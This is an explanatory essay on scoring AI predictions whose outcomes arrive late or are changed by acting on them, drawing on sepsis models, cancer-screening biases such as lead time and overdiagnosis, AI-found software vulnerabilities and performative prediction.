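# Evaluating AI predictions when the outcome comes late or is changed by acting on them

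## What a prediction can be scored against

Evaluating a prediction usually means comparing it with what happened afterwards. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, anyone can later look up whether it rained. Many of the predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make about people are harder to check. If a model estimates someone's risk of a heart attack over ten years, it can take ten years to learn whether they had one. A hospital model may warn that a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors then treat the patient and sepsis never develops, it is hard to tell whether the warning was right. Cancer screening has had both problems for decades, and they also affect hospital alarms and forecasts of political crises.

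A prediction can be correct when it is made and still not match the recorded outcomes, because people acted on it. For example, a model might correctly give 1,000 hospital patients a 40% risk of a serious event, meaning that 400 of them would have the event if doctors did not act on the prediction. Doctors see the warnings and treat all 1,000. The treatment halves the risk, preventing 200 events, and the other 200 still occur. An auditor who later compares the 400 events forecast with the 200 on record would wrongly conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two.

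*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts a fall in blood pressure within six hours among patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to the forecast by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds, the model appears to overestimate risk. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and staff may stop trusting a tool that was helping them.

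Rescaling the model can harm patients. If the hospital rescales it so that 40% becomes 20%, and doctors treat only patients above 30%, the next such patient goes untreated and faces the original 40% risk. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue for finding out why a model's numbers are off before adjusting them, and here the reason would be that the treatment worked.

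### What the usual scores measure

Every score needs a ground truth, the outcome the prediction is compared with. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a fairly easy case, the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The paper's data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The tumour is already benign or malignant when the model makes its estimate, and the choice of operation doesn't change that.

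Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of an event, about 30 of them will have it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, write this condition as E[Y | f(X) = α] = α. This means that among the cases to which the model f gives probability α based on their features X, the outcome Y (1 for an event, 0 for none) averages α. A cruder check divides the number of observed events by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. For the 1,000 treated patients it is 0.5, with 200 events observed and 400 expected.

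Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases by risk. Its usual measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random case with the event ranks above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, because the order would stay the same, but even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against the more thorough operation.

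Treatment also changes this score. The example could include another 1,000 patients whose risk the model correctly puts at 10% and whom the doctors don't treat. If the doctors treated nobody, the AUC across all 2,000 patients would be 0.70, counting ties as half. Treating the high-risk group and halving its events lowers the AUC to 0.60, because the two groups' event rates are then closer.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1, averaged over cases, and lower is better. A 40% forecast scores 0.36 if the event occurs and 0.16 if it does not. Over the original 1,000 patients, that averages 0.24 without treatment and 0.20 with it. The Brier score improves even though calibration gets worse, because rarer events are easier to score well on. Always forecasting the average scores 0.25 when half of all cases have the event, but 0.09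 when a tenth do. Forecasting 20% for every treated patient would score 0.16, better than the model's 0.20.

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. But the true probability in this hospital's records is the probability of an event after treatment. The score therefore favours a model that outputs 20%, and a doctor who mistook 20% for the risk without treatment might decide not to treat. Van Calster and colleagues hold that good discrimination and calibration do not by themselves justify using a model for decisions, and this example illustrates why.

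### Late outcomes and altered outcomes

The terms for describing what went wrong come from the statistics of cause and effect. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) described a model he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. In this model, each patient has a potential outcome for every action the doctor could take, including those the doctor doesn't take. A potential outcome is what would happen to the patient under that action. If Y₁ is the patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ is the outcome without it, the effect of treatment on that patient is Y₁ − Y₀.

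If a patient received treatment and stayed well, her Y₁ is 0. The treatment kept her well if her Y₀ is 1, and made no difference if her Y₀ is 0. Y₀ is her counterfactual outcome, the potential outcome under the action that the doctor did not take, and nobody will ever observe it. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He granted that some cases look like exceptions. Someone can flick a light switch on and off and seem to see both outcomes, if they assume that nothing else about the room changed in between. A similar assumption fails for a patient with sepsis, because she does not return to the condition she was in before treatment.

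The average effect of a treatment across a group is easier to estimate than its effect on one person. The estimate is the average outcome among treated patients (Y₁) minus the average outcome among untreated patients (Y₀). In the example, it is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, or 200 fewer events per 1,000 patients. The estimate is only as good as the method of deciding who gets treated, which is why much of the evidence on these questions comes from randomized trials.

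Delay is a separate problem, and in principle a milder one, because anyone who waits will learn the outcome. Researchers who cannot wait often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome they care about. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that measured blood pressure at two months as a surrogate for stroke, heart disease and death. Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the field and the definition. Using a surrogate makes a trial shorter, smaller and cheaper, but it leaves more doubt about whether the treatment improves the outcome people care about and makes harms less likely to be noticed.

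When acting on a prediction changes the outcome, waiting longer does not reveal what would have happened otherwise. The blood-pressure forecast in the sepsis example covers only six hours, but once the patient has received fluids, no one can observe what the blood pressure would have been without them. A surrogate measured earlier does not solve this, because it is also measured on a treated patient.

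Many real predictions have outcomes that come late and are also changed by acting on the prediction. QRISK3, a model that British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. A score from 2026 comes due in 2036, and by then some patients will have started taking statins. The model's developers ignored such later prescriptions. As van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues explain in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025), a person may get a low score because similar people in the data went on to receive statins, so a low score does not guarantee that the person's risk would be low without statins.

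Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. Such a prediction can help prevent the outcome or help cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts a readmission warning that leads a hospital to prevent the readmission with a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

### Four questions behind one number

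"The patient's risk" sounds like a single quantity. It can be an answer, or part of an answer, to any of these:

1. What would happen if nobody acted?
2. What will happen given the usual response?
3. What would happen under each possible action?
4. Does using the system improve results?

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) shows that the right risk estimate for a patient depends on the question being asked, and that the answers can differ widely. The study followed 2,045 Dutch patients from the start of dialysis, with death as the event and a kidney transplant as the possible later treatment. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the estimated risk of dying within ten years was 59–62% if no transplants were available, depending on which of four estimation methods was used. With transplants at the usual rate, it was 43%. The chance of dying before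 receiving a transplant was 34%, and the chance of being alive after ten years without having received one was 5%.

Published models often leave this unspecified. The same paper cites a review that found 16 models of time to death on dialysis. The developers of five of them did not report how they had handled transplants, so readers can't tell which risk those models predict.

To estimate what would happen without treatment, evaluators need data on untreated people who otherwise resemble those now awaiting a decision. The untreated arm of a randomized trial provides such data. Records from before the treatment existed might too, but they are rare and may no longer fit current practice. Ordinary records can be used only under three strong assumptions. First, they must contain everything that influenced doctors' decisions to treat and also affects the outcome, including measurements that changed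 over time. Evaluators cannot tell from the data whether doctors had reasons that nobody recorded. Second, the records must include some patients of every type who stayed untreated for the whole period. If doctors treat all patients of a certain type within a year, the records contain no information about how such patients would fare untreated in the second year. Third, a patient's untreated risk must be the same whether or not the treatment exists. This assumption fails if people would behave differently knowing that no treatment was available.

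A prediction of what will happen given the usual response is easier to score. Researchers follow patients through whatever care they receive and apply the ordinary scores. A silent trial, in which a model makes predictions on live cases but nobody sees them, tests this kind of prediction, because the predictions can't alter the outcome and doctors treat patients as they always have. The result holds only while doctors keep treating patients that way. Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. The low figure may well have been accurate for asthma patients under that care, but it would have been dangerous to send them home because of it.

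Comparing the possible actions requires an estimate of the risk under each one. The most direct source is a randomized trial of the treatment, large enough to separate one kind of patient from another, though trials tend to be small and to exclude many of the people whom doctors see. Changing the treatment entry in an existing model can give misleading estimates. For example, PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15% for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. If the entry is changed to "no medication", the risk falls to 11%. That drop is not a reason for her to stop the medication, because people taking it were probably sicker to begin with. They may, for instance, have had an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, which the model leaves out.

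Whether using the system improves results depends on the prediction, whether staff heed it, and the treatment they give. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test. Investigators randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model, then compare the average outcomes of patients in the two groups, so they don't need to know any single patient's counterfactual outcome. Planning, enrolment and analysis take years, however, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that patients and practice may change so much in that time that the model is outdated by the end.

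The example of the 1,000 patients shows that this last question is only loosely related to the others. If the treatment had been useless, 400 of them would have had the event, and the model would have been perfectly calibrated but helped nobody. If the doctors would have treated half of the patients without any model, 300 patients would have had the event without it, so the model prevented 100 events rather than 200. A model that predicted an 80% risk for the same patients would have been badly wrong but would have led to the same treatment and the same 200 events.

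### When a flagged case comes to nothing

Of the 1,000 patients, 800 had no event. Assuming the treatment never causes the event, about 600 of them would have stayed well without it, and it prevented the event in the other 200. The charts in both groups show a high risk score, a course of treatment and no event, so there is no way to tell from a chart which group a patient belongs to. For any one of the 800, the chance that the treatment prevented the event is one in four.

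When the harm a warning predicted doesn't occur, there are three possible explanations. The warning may have been a false alarm, with nothing there to find. It may have correctly detected a condition that would never have caused harm, which screening researchers call overdiagnosis. Or people may have prevented the harm by acting on the warning.

Further tests sometimes narrow this down. If a model flags a scan and a biopsy finds cancer, the flag was not a false alarm. This check is available only for people who have the biopsy, and statisticians call the outcomes selective labels when records hold them only for such people. The biopsy also does not show whether the cancer would ever have troubled the patient. According to the review *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, doctors cannot tell at the time of an early diagnosis whether a condition is harmless or would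 later cause symptoms, so they manage all such conditions alike.

Even a patient's death does not always show whether his cancer was dangerous. *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* counted 247 men out of 569 who died with a history of prostate cancer but of another cause. Some may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them, and others a dangerous one that doctors treated successfully. The investigators could not tell the two groups apart.

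The same ambiguity applies to public warnings. Fybish and Susnjak mention forecasts of pandemic deaths. When governments respond by restricting contact, fewer people die than the forecast implied, and the public may decide that the forecasters were wrong and trust them less next time. A hospital can at least compare groups. If it chose at random which flagged patients to treat, about 800 in every 1,000 treated patients would stay well, compared with 600 in every 1,000 untreated ones. The difference of 200 would be the harm prevented, though nobody could identify which patients had benefited.

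## Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis

Comparing groups can still mislead if the groups include only people with a diagnosis. The usual statistic for such groups is five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Screening changes who is diagnosed and when, so it can raise five-year survival without delaying any deaths. Early warnings from AI systems can look more useful than they are for similar reasons.

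*Assessment of Cancer Screening* (Marcus, 2022) divides the course of a cancer into four phases. In Phase A the cancer exists but a screening test can't find it. In Phase B a test can find it, but the patient has no symptoms. Symptoms appear in Phase C, and in Phase D the cancer kills the patient. Screening is meant to move the diagnosis from Phase C to Phase B, which prevents deaths only if treatment works better in Phase B. Marcus calls the scheme a gross simplification, since some cancers stall or shrink and many patients die of something else.

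### Lead time

A man is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67, after a persistent cough and weight loss, and dies at 70. Among patients like him, five-year survival is 0%. If screening had found the same cancer when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, five-year survival would be 100%, even though he would have lived no longer. This example comes from the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, a US government guide to screening statistics.

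The time from diagnosis to death is L + R, where L is the lead time, by which screening brings the diagnosis forward, and R is the time from when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis until death. For this man L is 7 years and R is 3, so his survival after diagnosis goes from 3 years to 10. If starting treatment earlier made it work better, R would be longer. Five-year survival depends only on whether L + R is at least 5, so a longer L can raise it just as a longer R can.

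Subtracting L would solve the problem if L were known. Marcus points out that nobody can calculate an actual patient's lead time, because the date on which symptoms would have led to a diagnosis is counterfactual.

Even experienced doctors can overlook lead time. The biostatistician Donald Berry told the National Cancer Institute about an oncologist who was sure that mammography was very effective, because breast cancer patients who twenty years earlier would have died within five years were now still coming back after fifteen. Berry replied that lead time could account for the whole difference.

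### Length bias

Screening also finds some kinds of cancer more readily than others. Suppose 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing tumours arise each year. Fast ones are detectable for 1 year before they cause symptoms, and slow ones for 4 years. On any given day, 100 fast tumours and 400 slow ones are detectable but have not yet caused symptoms. Screening the whole population once, with a test that misses none of them, would find all 500, and 80% would be slow.

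The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let S be the time for which a case is detectable. The chance that a single screen catches a case is proportional to S, so among the cases found, those with a period of s years are over-represented by a factor of s/E[S], where E[S] is the average period among all cases. Averaging S over the cases found therefore gives

E[S²] / E[S] = E[S] + Var(S) / E[S].

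In the example, E[S] is 2.5 years and E[S²] is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, so the average detectable period among the tumours found is 8.5/2.5 = 3.4 years. The bias grows as detectable periods vary more between cases, and it disappears only if they are all the same.

Slow tumours usually have a better prognosis, so finding a larger share of them makes the screen look good. Suppose slow tumours make up half of all cases but 80% of those the screen finds. Suppose also that, whatever doctors do, 90% of patients with slow tumours and 30% of those with fast ones are alive five years after symptoms would have appeared. Then 60% of all patients are alive at that point, compared with 78% of those whose tumours the screen found. The gap of 18 percentage points comes entirely from the larger share of slow tumours, not from any benefit of screening or from lead time.

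The share of slow tumours among those found also depends on how often people are screened. If everyone comes back two years later, the second screen finds all 200 slow tumours that became detectable in the meantime. It finds only 100 of the 200 fast ones, because the other 100 have already caused symptoms, so 67% of the tumours it finds are slow. With yearly screens and a perfect test, that share would fall to 50%, because even the fast tumours would still be detectable at the next visit. Real tumours can be faster than the ones in this example. Marcus describes a cancer that is detectable for only three months, which a yearly screen will usually miss.

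### Overdiagnosis

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Suppose symptoms lead doctors to diagnose 100 cancers, and 40 of the patients are alive after five years. A new test finds those 100 cancers and another 50 that would never have harmed anyone. If treatment does no better than before, 90 of the 150 patients are alive after five years, so survival rises from 40% to 60% even though the same 60 people have died. If the original survival is s and the test adds h harmless cases for each original one, survival becomes (s + h)/(1 + h). In a more extreme example from the National Cancer Institute, adding 2,000 harmless cases to 1,000 cancers raises survival from 40% to 80%.

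Harmless cases also distort the mix of stages. If 50 of the original 100 cancers were early-stage, the test raises the early-stage share from 50% to 67%, because all the added cases are early, but there are still 50 late-stage cancers. *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection* (2024) therefore recommends counting the people diagnosed at a late stage rather than measuring their share of all diagnoses.

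Whether a finding is an overdiagnosis depends partly on what else happens to the person, so even an ordinary tumour can be overdiagnosed. Marcus describes two fictional men, John and James, whose cancers a screen finds on the same day. John's would have caused symptoms six months later, and he is still alive then. James's would have taken eleven months, but he dies of a heart attack after six. James's cancer was growing, but it counts as overdiagnosed because without the screen neither he nor his doctors would ever have known about it.

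The usual sign of overdiagnosis in a population is that diagnoses rise while deaths stay level. Thyroid cancer is the best-known example, and the 2024 review cites an estimate that 90% of cases in South Korea were overdiagnosed. This pattern is harder to interpret when treatment changes at the same time. In Australia, melanoma diagnoses doubled over about 30 years from 1982, while the death rate rose by around 30%. After 2013, deaths fell by 38% within three years, probably because of new drugs, while diagnoses kept rising. The review concludes that overdiagnosis explains at least part of the growth in diagnoses, but that melanoma may also have become more common. Randomized trials provide better evidence of how much overdiagnosis a test causes.

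In each of these examples, survival improves but the number of deaths stays the same. To find out whether screening saves lives, researchers therefore count deaths among everyone offered screening, including those who never receive a diagnosis. The National Cancer Institute describes a survey of 412 primary care doctors in which 81% correctly thought that lower mortality shows that a test saves lives, but 76% wrongly thought the same of better five-year survival. The doctors were three times as likely to recommend a hypothetical test supported by survival figures as one supported by mortality figures.

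### A simulated cancer that no treatment helps

Downey (2026), in *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, shows how large these effects can be. He was responding to a video about full-body scans for healthy people, in which the writer Nassim Taleb and the entrepreneur Emi Gal took the much higher survival of patients with early-stage cancer as proof that early detection is worthwhile. Downey simulated a cancer for which early detection has no benefit and checked whether the same survival figures would appear.

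His model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another in each time step. Each step is one year. A tumour can be local, regional (spread to nearby tissue) or distant (spread to other organs). At each stage it is either undetected (U1, U2, U3) or diagnosed (D1, D2, D3). The last state, M, is death.

Every tumour starts in U1. Each year it has a 15% chance of spreading regionally, to U2, and a 9% chance of being diagnosed. In U2 the yearly chances are 16% for distant spread, to U3, and 18% for diagnosis. In U3 the yearly chance of diagnosis is 80%. Downey sets the effect of treatment to zero, so tumours keep spreading at the same rates after diagnosis, 15% a year from D1 to D2 and 16% from D2 to D3. In D3, 30% of patients die each year.

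Downey simulated 10,000 of these tumours over 100 years and compared the results with US registry data for colon and rectal cancers.

| Stage at diagnosis | Five-year survival, simulated | Five-year survival, real | Share of diagnoses, simulated | Share of diagnoses, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 95% | 91% | 38% | 38% |
| Regional | 72% | 74% | 33% | 38% |
| Distant | 17% | 16% | 29% | 24% |

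Some of these figures are easy to check by hand. A patient in D3 has a 70% chance of surviving each year, so five-year survival is 0.7⁵, or 17%. A tumour leaves U1 either by diagnosis (9%) or by spreading (15%), so the share diagnosed there is 9/24, or 38%. Survival is high after a local diagnosis because the tumour must pass through two more stages before it can kill, which rarely takes less than five years.

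Lead time alone produces this pattern. Every simulated tumour is eventually fatal, so there is no overdiagnosis, and all tumours follow the same rates, so there is no slower type that screening would detect more often. Early diagnosis in the model shortens life by about a year, because a simulated patient can't die before diagnosis and a tumour that reaches the distant stage undetected takes 1.25 years on average to be found. Downey acknowledges that ruling out death before diagnosis is unrealistic, but argues that adding states to the model would only make the real figures easier to match.

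The model has seven adjustable numbers, while the data supply only five independent figures, so a good fit is no surprise. Downey makes the same observation and concludes that we can't tell from the table whether the treatment is useful, because a useless treatment and a useful one can both reproduce it. He doesn't claim that treatment for colon cancer is useless, and other evidence shows that it often works.

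He also examines the belief that a patient who died after a late diagnosis would have lived if doctors had found the cancer early. Suppose doctors find 100 tumours early and treat them all, and 91 patients survive. If 50 of them would have survived untreated, treatment saved 41 of the other 50. Someone who died of cancer had a dangerous tumour, so the chance that early treatment would have saved them is 41 out of 50, or 82%, rather than 91%. It would be lower if more of the 100 tumours were harmless. A cancer that had already spread widely in 2020 may last have been local in 2010, so whether early treatment would have kept the patient alive until 2025 is a question about fifteen-year survival.

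Researchers disagree about whether survival figures are worthless. Welch and colleagues argued in 2000 that changes in five-year survival over time "bear little relationship to changes in cancer mortality". Frank Lichtenberg replied in 2010 that the critics may have been too harsh. He considers the trend an imperfect but useful measure of progress, because better therapy accounts for part of the long-run rise in survival. Downey accepts that Welch's conclusion may be too strong, but argues that survival rates alone can't show how much of the rise comes from better therapy, and that the share differs from one cancer to another.

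A 2014 study by Cho and colleagues, which Downey quotes, partly supports both of them. For colon cancer, survival improved between 1975 and 2010 while cases and deaths fell, which points to real progress. For melanoma, kidney cancer and thyroid cancer, survival also improved, but cases rose and mortality didn't change. Lichtenberg is right that a rise in survival can reflect better treatment, but figures on cases and deaths were needed to show where it did.

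### From tumours to AI alarms

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that raise alarms. Suppose a system that monitors the pumps in a chemical plant gives a warning 12 days before a pump fails, and technicians would have noticed the noise 9 days before. Counting from the alarm to the failure would give a lead time of 12 days, but the actual lead time is 3. Whether those 3 days help depends on how long a spare part takes to arrive. If it takes 10 days, the alarm saves the pump. If it takes 2 days, the technicians could have saved the pump without the alarm, and if it takes 14, the part arrives too late even with it.

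Rewarding early warnings also favours systems that raise alarms often. Suppose evaluators count a failure as predicted if any alarm came in the 30 days before it. A system that raised an alarm at random on one day in ten would be credited with predicting 96% of failures (1 − 0.9³⁰), and the first alarm would come about three weeks ahead on average. Evaluators would need to count the alarms that were not followed by a failure to see that the system was useless.

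Length bias can enter through the test set. If engineers build one by inspecting every pump on a single day, it will contain too many slow faults. With the detectable periods from the tumour example, in months instead of years, 80% of the faults would be slow. A system that catches 95% of slow faults and 45% of fast ones would score 85% on this test set, although it would catch only 70% of the faults that arise. Engineers could correct the score by giving each fault a weight of 1/S, so that a fault detectable for four months counts a quarter as much as one detectable for a month. But if they repair a fault when they find it, they never learn how long it would have stayed detectable.

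In maintenance, the equivalent of overdiagnosis is a correct warning about a problem that would have stayed harmless. Suppose the system flags 150 pumps as worn, and an inspection confirms wear in all of them. Every flag is correct, but 50 of the pumps would have kept running until their scheduled replacement, much as James died before his cancer could trouble him. Only the other 100 flags could have prevented a failure, and once technicians have repaired every pump, nobody can tell from the maintenance log which flags those were. An AI system that reads scans likewise gets credit for finding harmless cancers when evaluators score it against biopsies.

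The plant's owner could use the same remedy as screening researchers and count failures among all pumps, flagged or not. In a trial that randomized whole plants, the difference in total failures between the groups would not depend on how early the alarms came or how many harmless faults they found.

### Software flaws that nobody attacked

Pumps are a convenient example because they wear out in similar ways. Software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system, are a harder case, and AI systems now find them in large numbers. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. The company's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known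 to have used had 1,363 entries for 2026, or about 1.4% of that year's total.

The figure doesn't show how many of the other 98.6% were overdiagnosed, because software makers and users patch flaws, and patching prevents attacks. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 flaws, so the catalogue contains 14 entries. If they would never have exploited any of the others, 98.6% of the flaws were harmless. But if patches stopped them from exploiting another 486, only 50% were harmless.

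The percentage has other problems. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report, explains that the 1.4% for the first half of the year compares newly exploited flaws with flaws published in the same period. These are different sets, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Many flaws from 2026 have not had time to be exploited. The number of published flaws also depends on which organizations can issue the official identifiers. More can now do so, which is one reason Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks both counts, does not divide one by the other.

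The trends do resemble the population sign of overdiagnosis. Garrity found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of newly exploited ones rose by 10%. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, roughly as many as in the two previous years. Many of the new findings may be harmless, but faster patching could also explain these figures, as could attackers not having had time to work through a longer list. Garrity says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up.

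So far, flaws that AI helped to find don't stand out in how often attackers exploit them. Of 1,061 that Garrity traced, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. He infers that such flaws are no more dangerous than others. VulnCheck's later *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, an AI company whose Project Glasswing gives selected organizations a model for finding flaws. Attackers had exploited two of them. This low count is weak evidence that the rest were harmless, because it doesn't separate flaws that nobody wanted to attack from flaws that somebody fixed in time.

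Anthropic's public ledger doesn't show how much patching has prevented either. Early in November it marked only 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed, but most of the findings were not yet public, so attackers may not have known about them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partner companies find in their own products and patch quietly.

Some findings are false positives. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. The maintainers had confirmed six others as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Only a confirmed flaw can be an overdiagnosis, and a low severity rating is a judgement about likely harm, so it doesn't show whether the flaw would have caused any.

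VulnCheck also runs "canaries", real vulnerable computers that it monitors for attacks. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on these computers using 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. The canaries are closer to untreated patients because they are deliberately left unpatched, so no patch hides the outcome. They still can't show what would have happened if nobody had patched, because attackers may lose interest in a flaw once most of their targets are protected.

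### Where the comparison with cancer fails

Treatment changes a tumour's course but detection alone does not, so it makes sense to ask when symptoms would have appeared without the screen. Publishing a software flaw, by contrast, can show attackers where to look. KIberblick relays an observation by the security firm CrowdStrike that, where working attack code was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. Kovacs reports in *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (2026) that in November 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in the website software Drupal that Anthropic's scanner had discovered. US federal agencies had three days to patch it. Finding such a flaw gives defenders a chance to catch up if attackers already knew about it, but helps cause the harm if attackers learned of it from the disclosure.

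Suppose an AI forecaster announces on Monday that a bank will fail, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails on Wednesday. To calculate the lead time, an evaluator would need the date on which people would have noticed the bank's trouble without the forecast. There may be no such date, because the forecast may have caused the failure of a bank that could have met ordinary withdrawals. A confidential warning to a regulator would be closer to the cancer case, because it would not affect the bank until the regulator acted on it.

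Even for cancer, the detectable period depends on the test as well as the disease. Marcus notes that a lung tumour may be in Phase B for a low-dose CT scan and still in Phase A for a chest X-ray, which shows less detail. Replacing an AI system with a more sensitive one would likewise change S for every case, so an estimate of length bias or overdiagnosis made with the old system may not hold for the new one.

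The formula for length bias needs a distribution of detectable periods, and estimates of overdiagnosis need many similar cases. An evaluator has neither when a system forecasts a one-off public event, such as the fall of a particular government within six months. Historians could list past political crises, but they would have to decide which ones were similar, and the list would probably favour crises that lasted long enough for someone to write about them. If the government stays in power, there is also no agreed test, equivalent to a biopsy, that can show whether it was ever in danger, so the evaluator can't tell a false alarm from a real crisis that would have passed on its own.

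## Predictions that change what they predict

Social scientists were discussing predictions that change their own outcomes long before anyone built an AI forecaster. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. He imagined a sound bank, the Last National Bank, whose depositors withdrew their money one Wednesday in 1932 because of a rumour that it was insolvent, and by the end of Thursday it was. He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen.

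Outcomes are poor evidence in such cases. Whoever spread the rumour could point to the closed bank as proof of having been right. Merton's real example was the American trade unionists who excluded Black workers because they believed them to be strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to the unionists to confirm their belief. Merton's evidence against it was that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit them. Records from industries where unions still excluded them could not have shown this.

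Merton thought such effects occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed. His counterexample, which Grunberg (1986) discusses in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, was a fire-control system that "obeys only natural laws". A model that automatically shuts down a pump when it predicts a failure would be similar.

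### Can a public forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction about prices would still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog.

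Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast of p, some supporters stay at home, and the candidate's share becomes 0.66 − 0.2p. A forecast of 60% will be wrong, because the candidate then gets 54%, but a forecast of 55% will be correct.

The 1954 papers showed that a forecast like this exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, so R(p) − p is zero or positive. At p = 1 the outcome can't be above the forecast, so R(p) − p is zero or negative. Because R(p) − p is continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and there the outcome matches the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to drawing a line from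 the left side of a square to the right, which must touch the diagonal if the pencil stays on the paper and inside the square.

The argument shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it, and it fails when the response to the forecast changes abruptly. In the hospital described earlier, patients have a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and doctors treat only those whose predicted risk is above 30%. If the model predicts more than 30%, doctors treat the patients and 20% have the event. If it predicts 30% or less, doctors don't treat them and 40% have it, so no prediction is correct.

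Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even when markets are well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still held in 1986 that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version.

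### Stable and optimal models

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the question into machine learning. Their framework centres on a distribution map, D(θ), where θ is a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ.

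The map covers more than the 1954 papers did, because a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may change their characteristics as well as their outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. Those it rates as risky may have to pay more interest, which makes default more likely, and customers who know about the model may change their payment patterns to get a better rating. The basic map leaves out history, so the same model always produces the same data, however many false alarms people have already lived through.

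Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D, where the loss might be the Brier score. The performative risk of a model is its risk on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Two definitions of a good model follow from this. A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θₛ)), the risk on the data θₛ has produced. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all models θ, with each model judged on the data it would produce. A model can have either property without the other.

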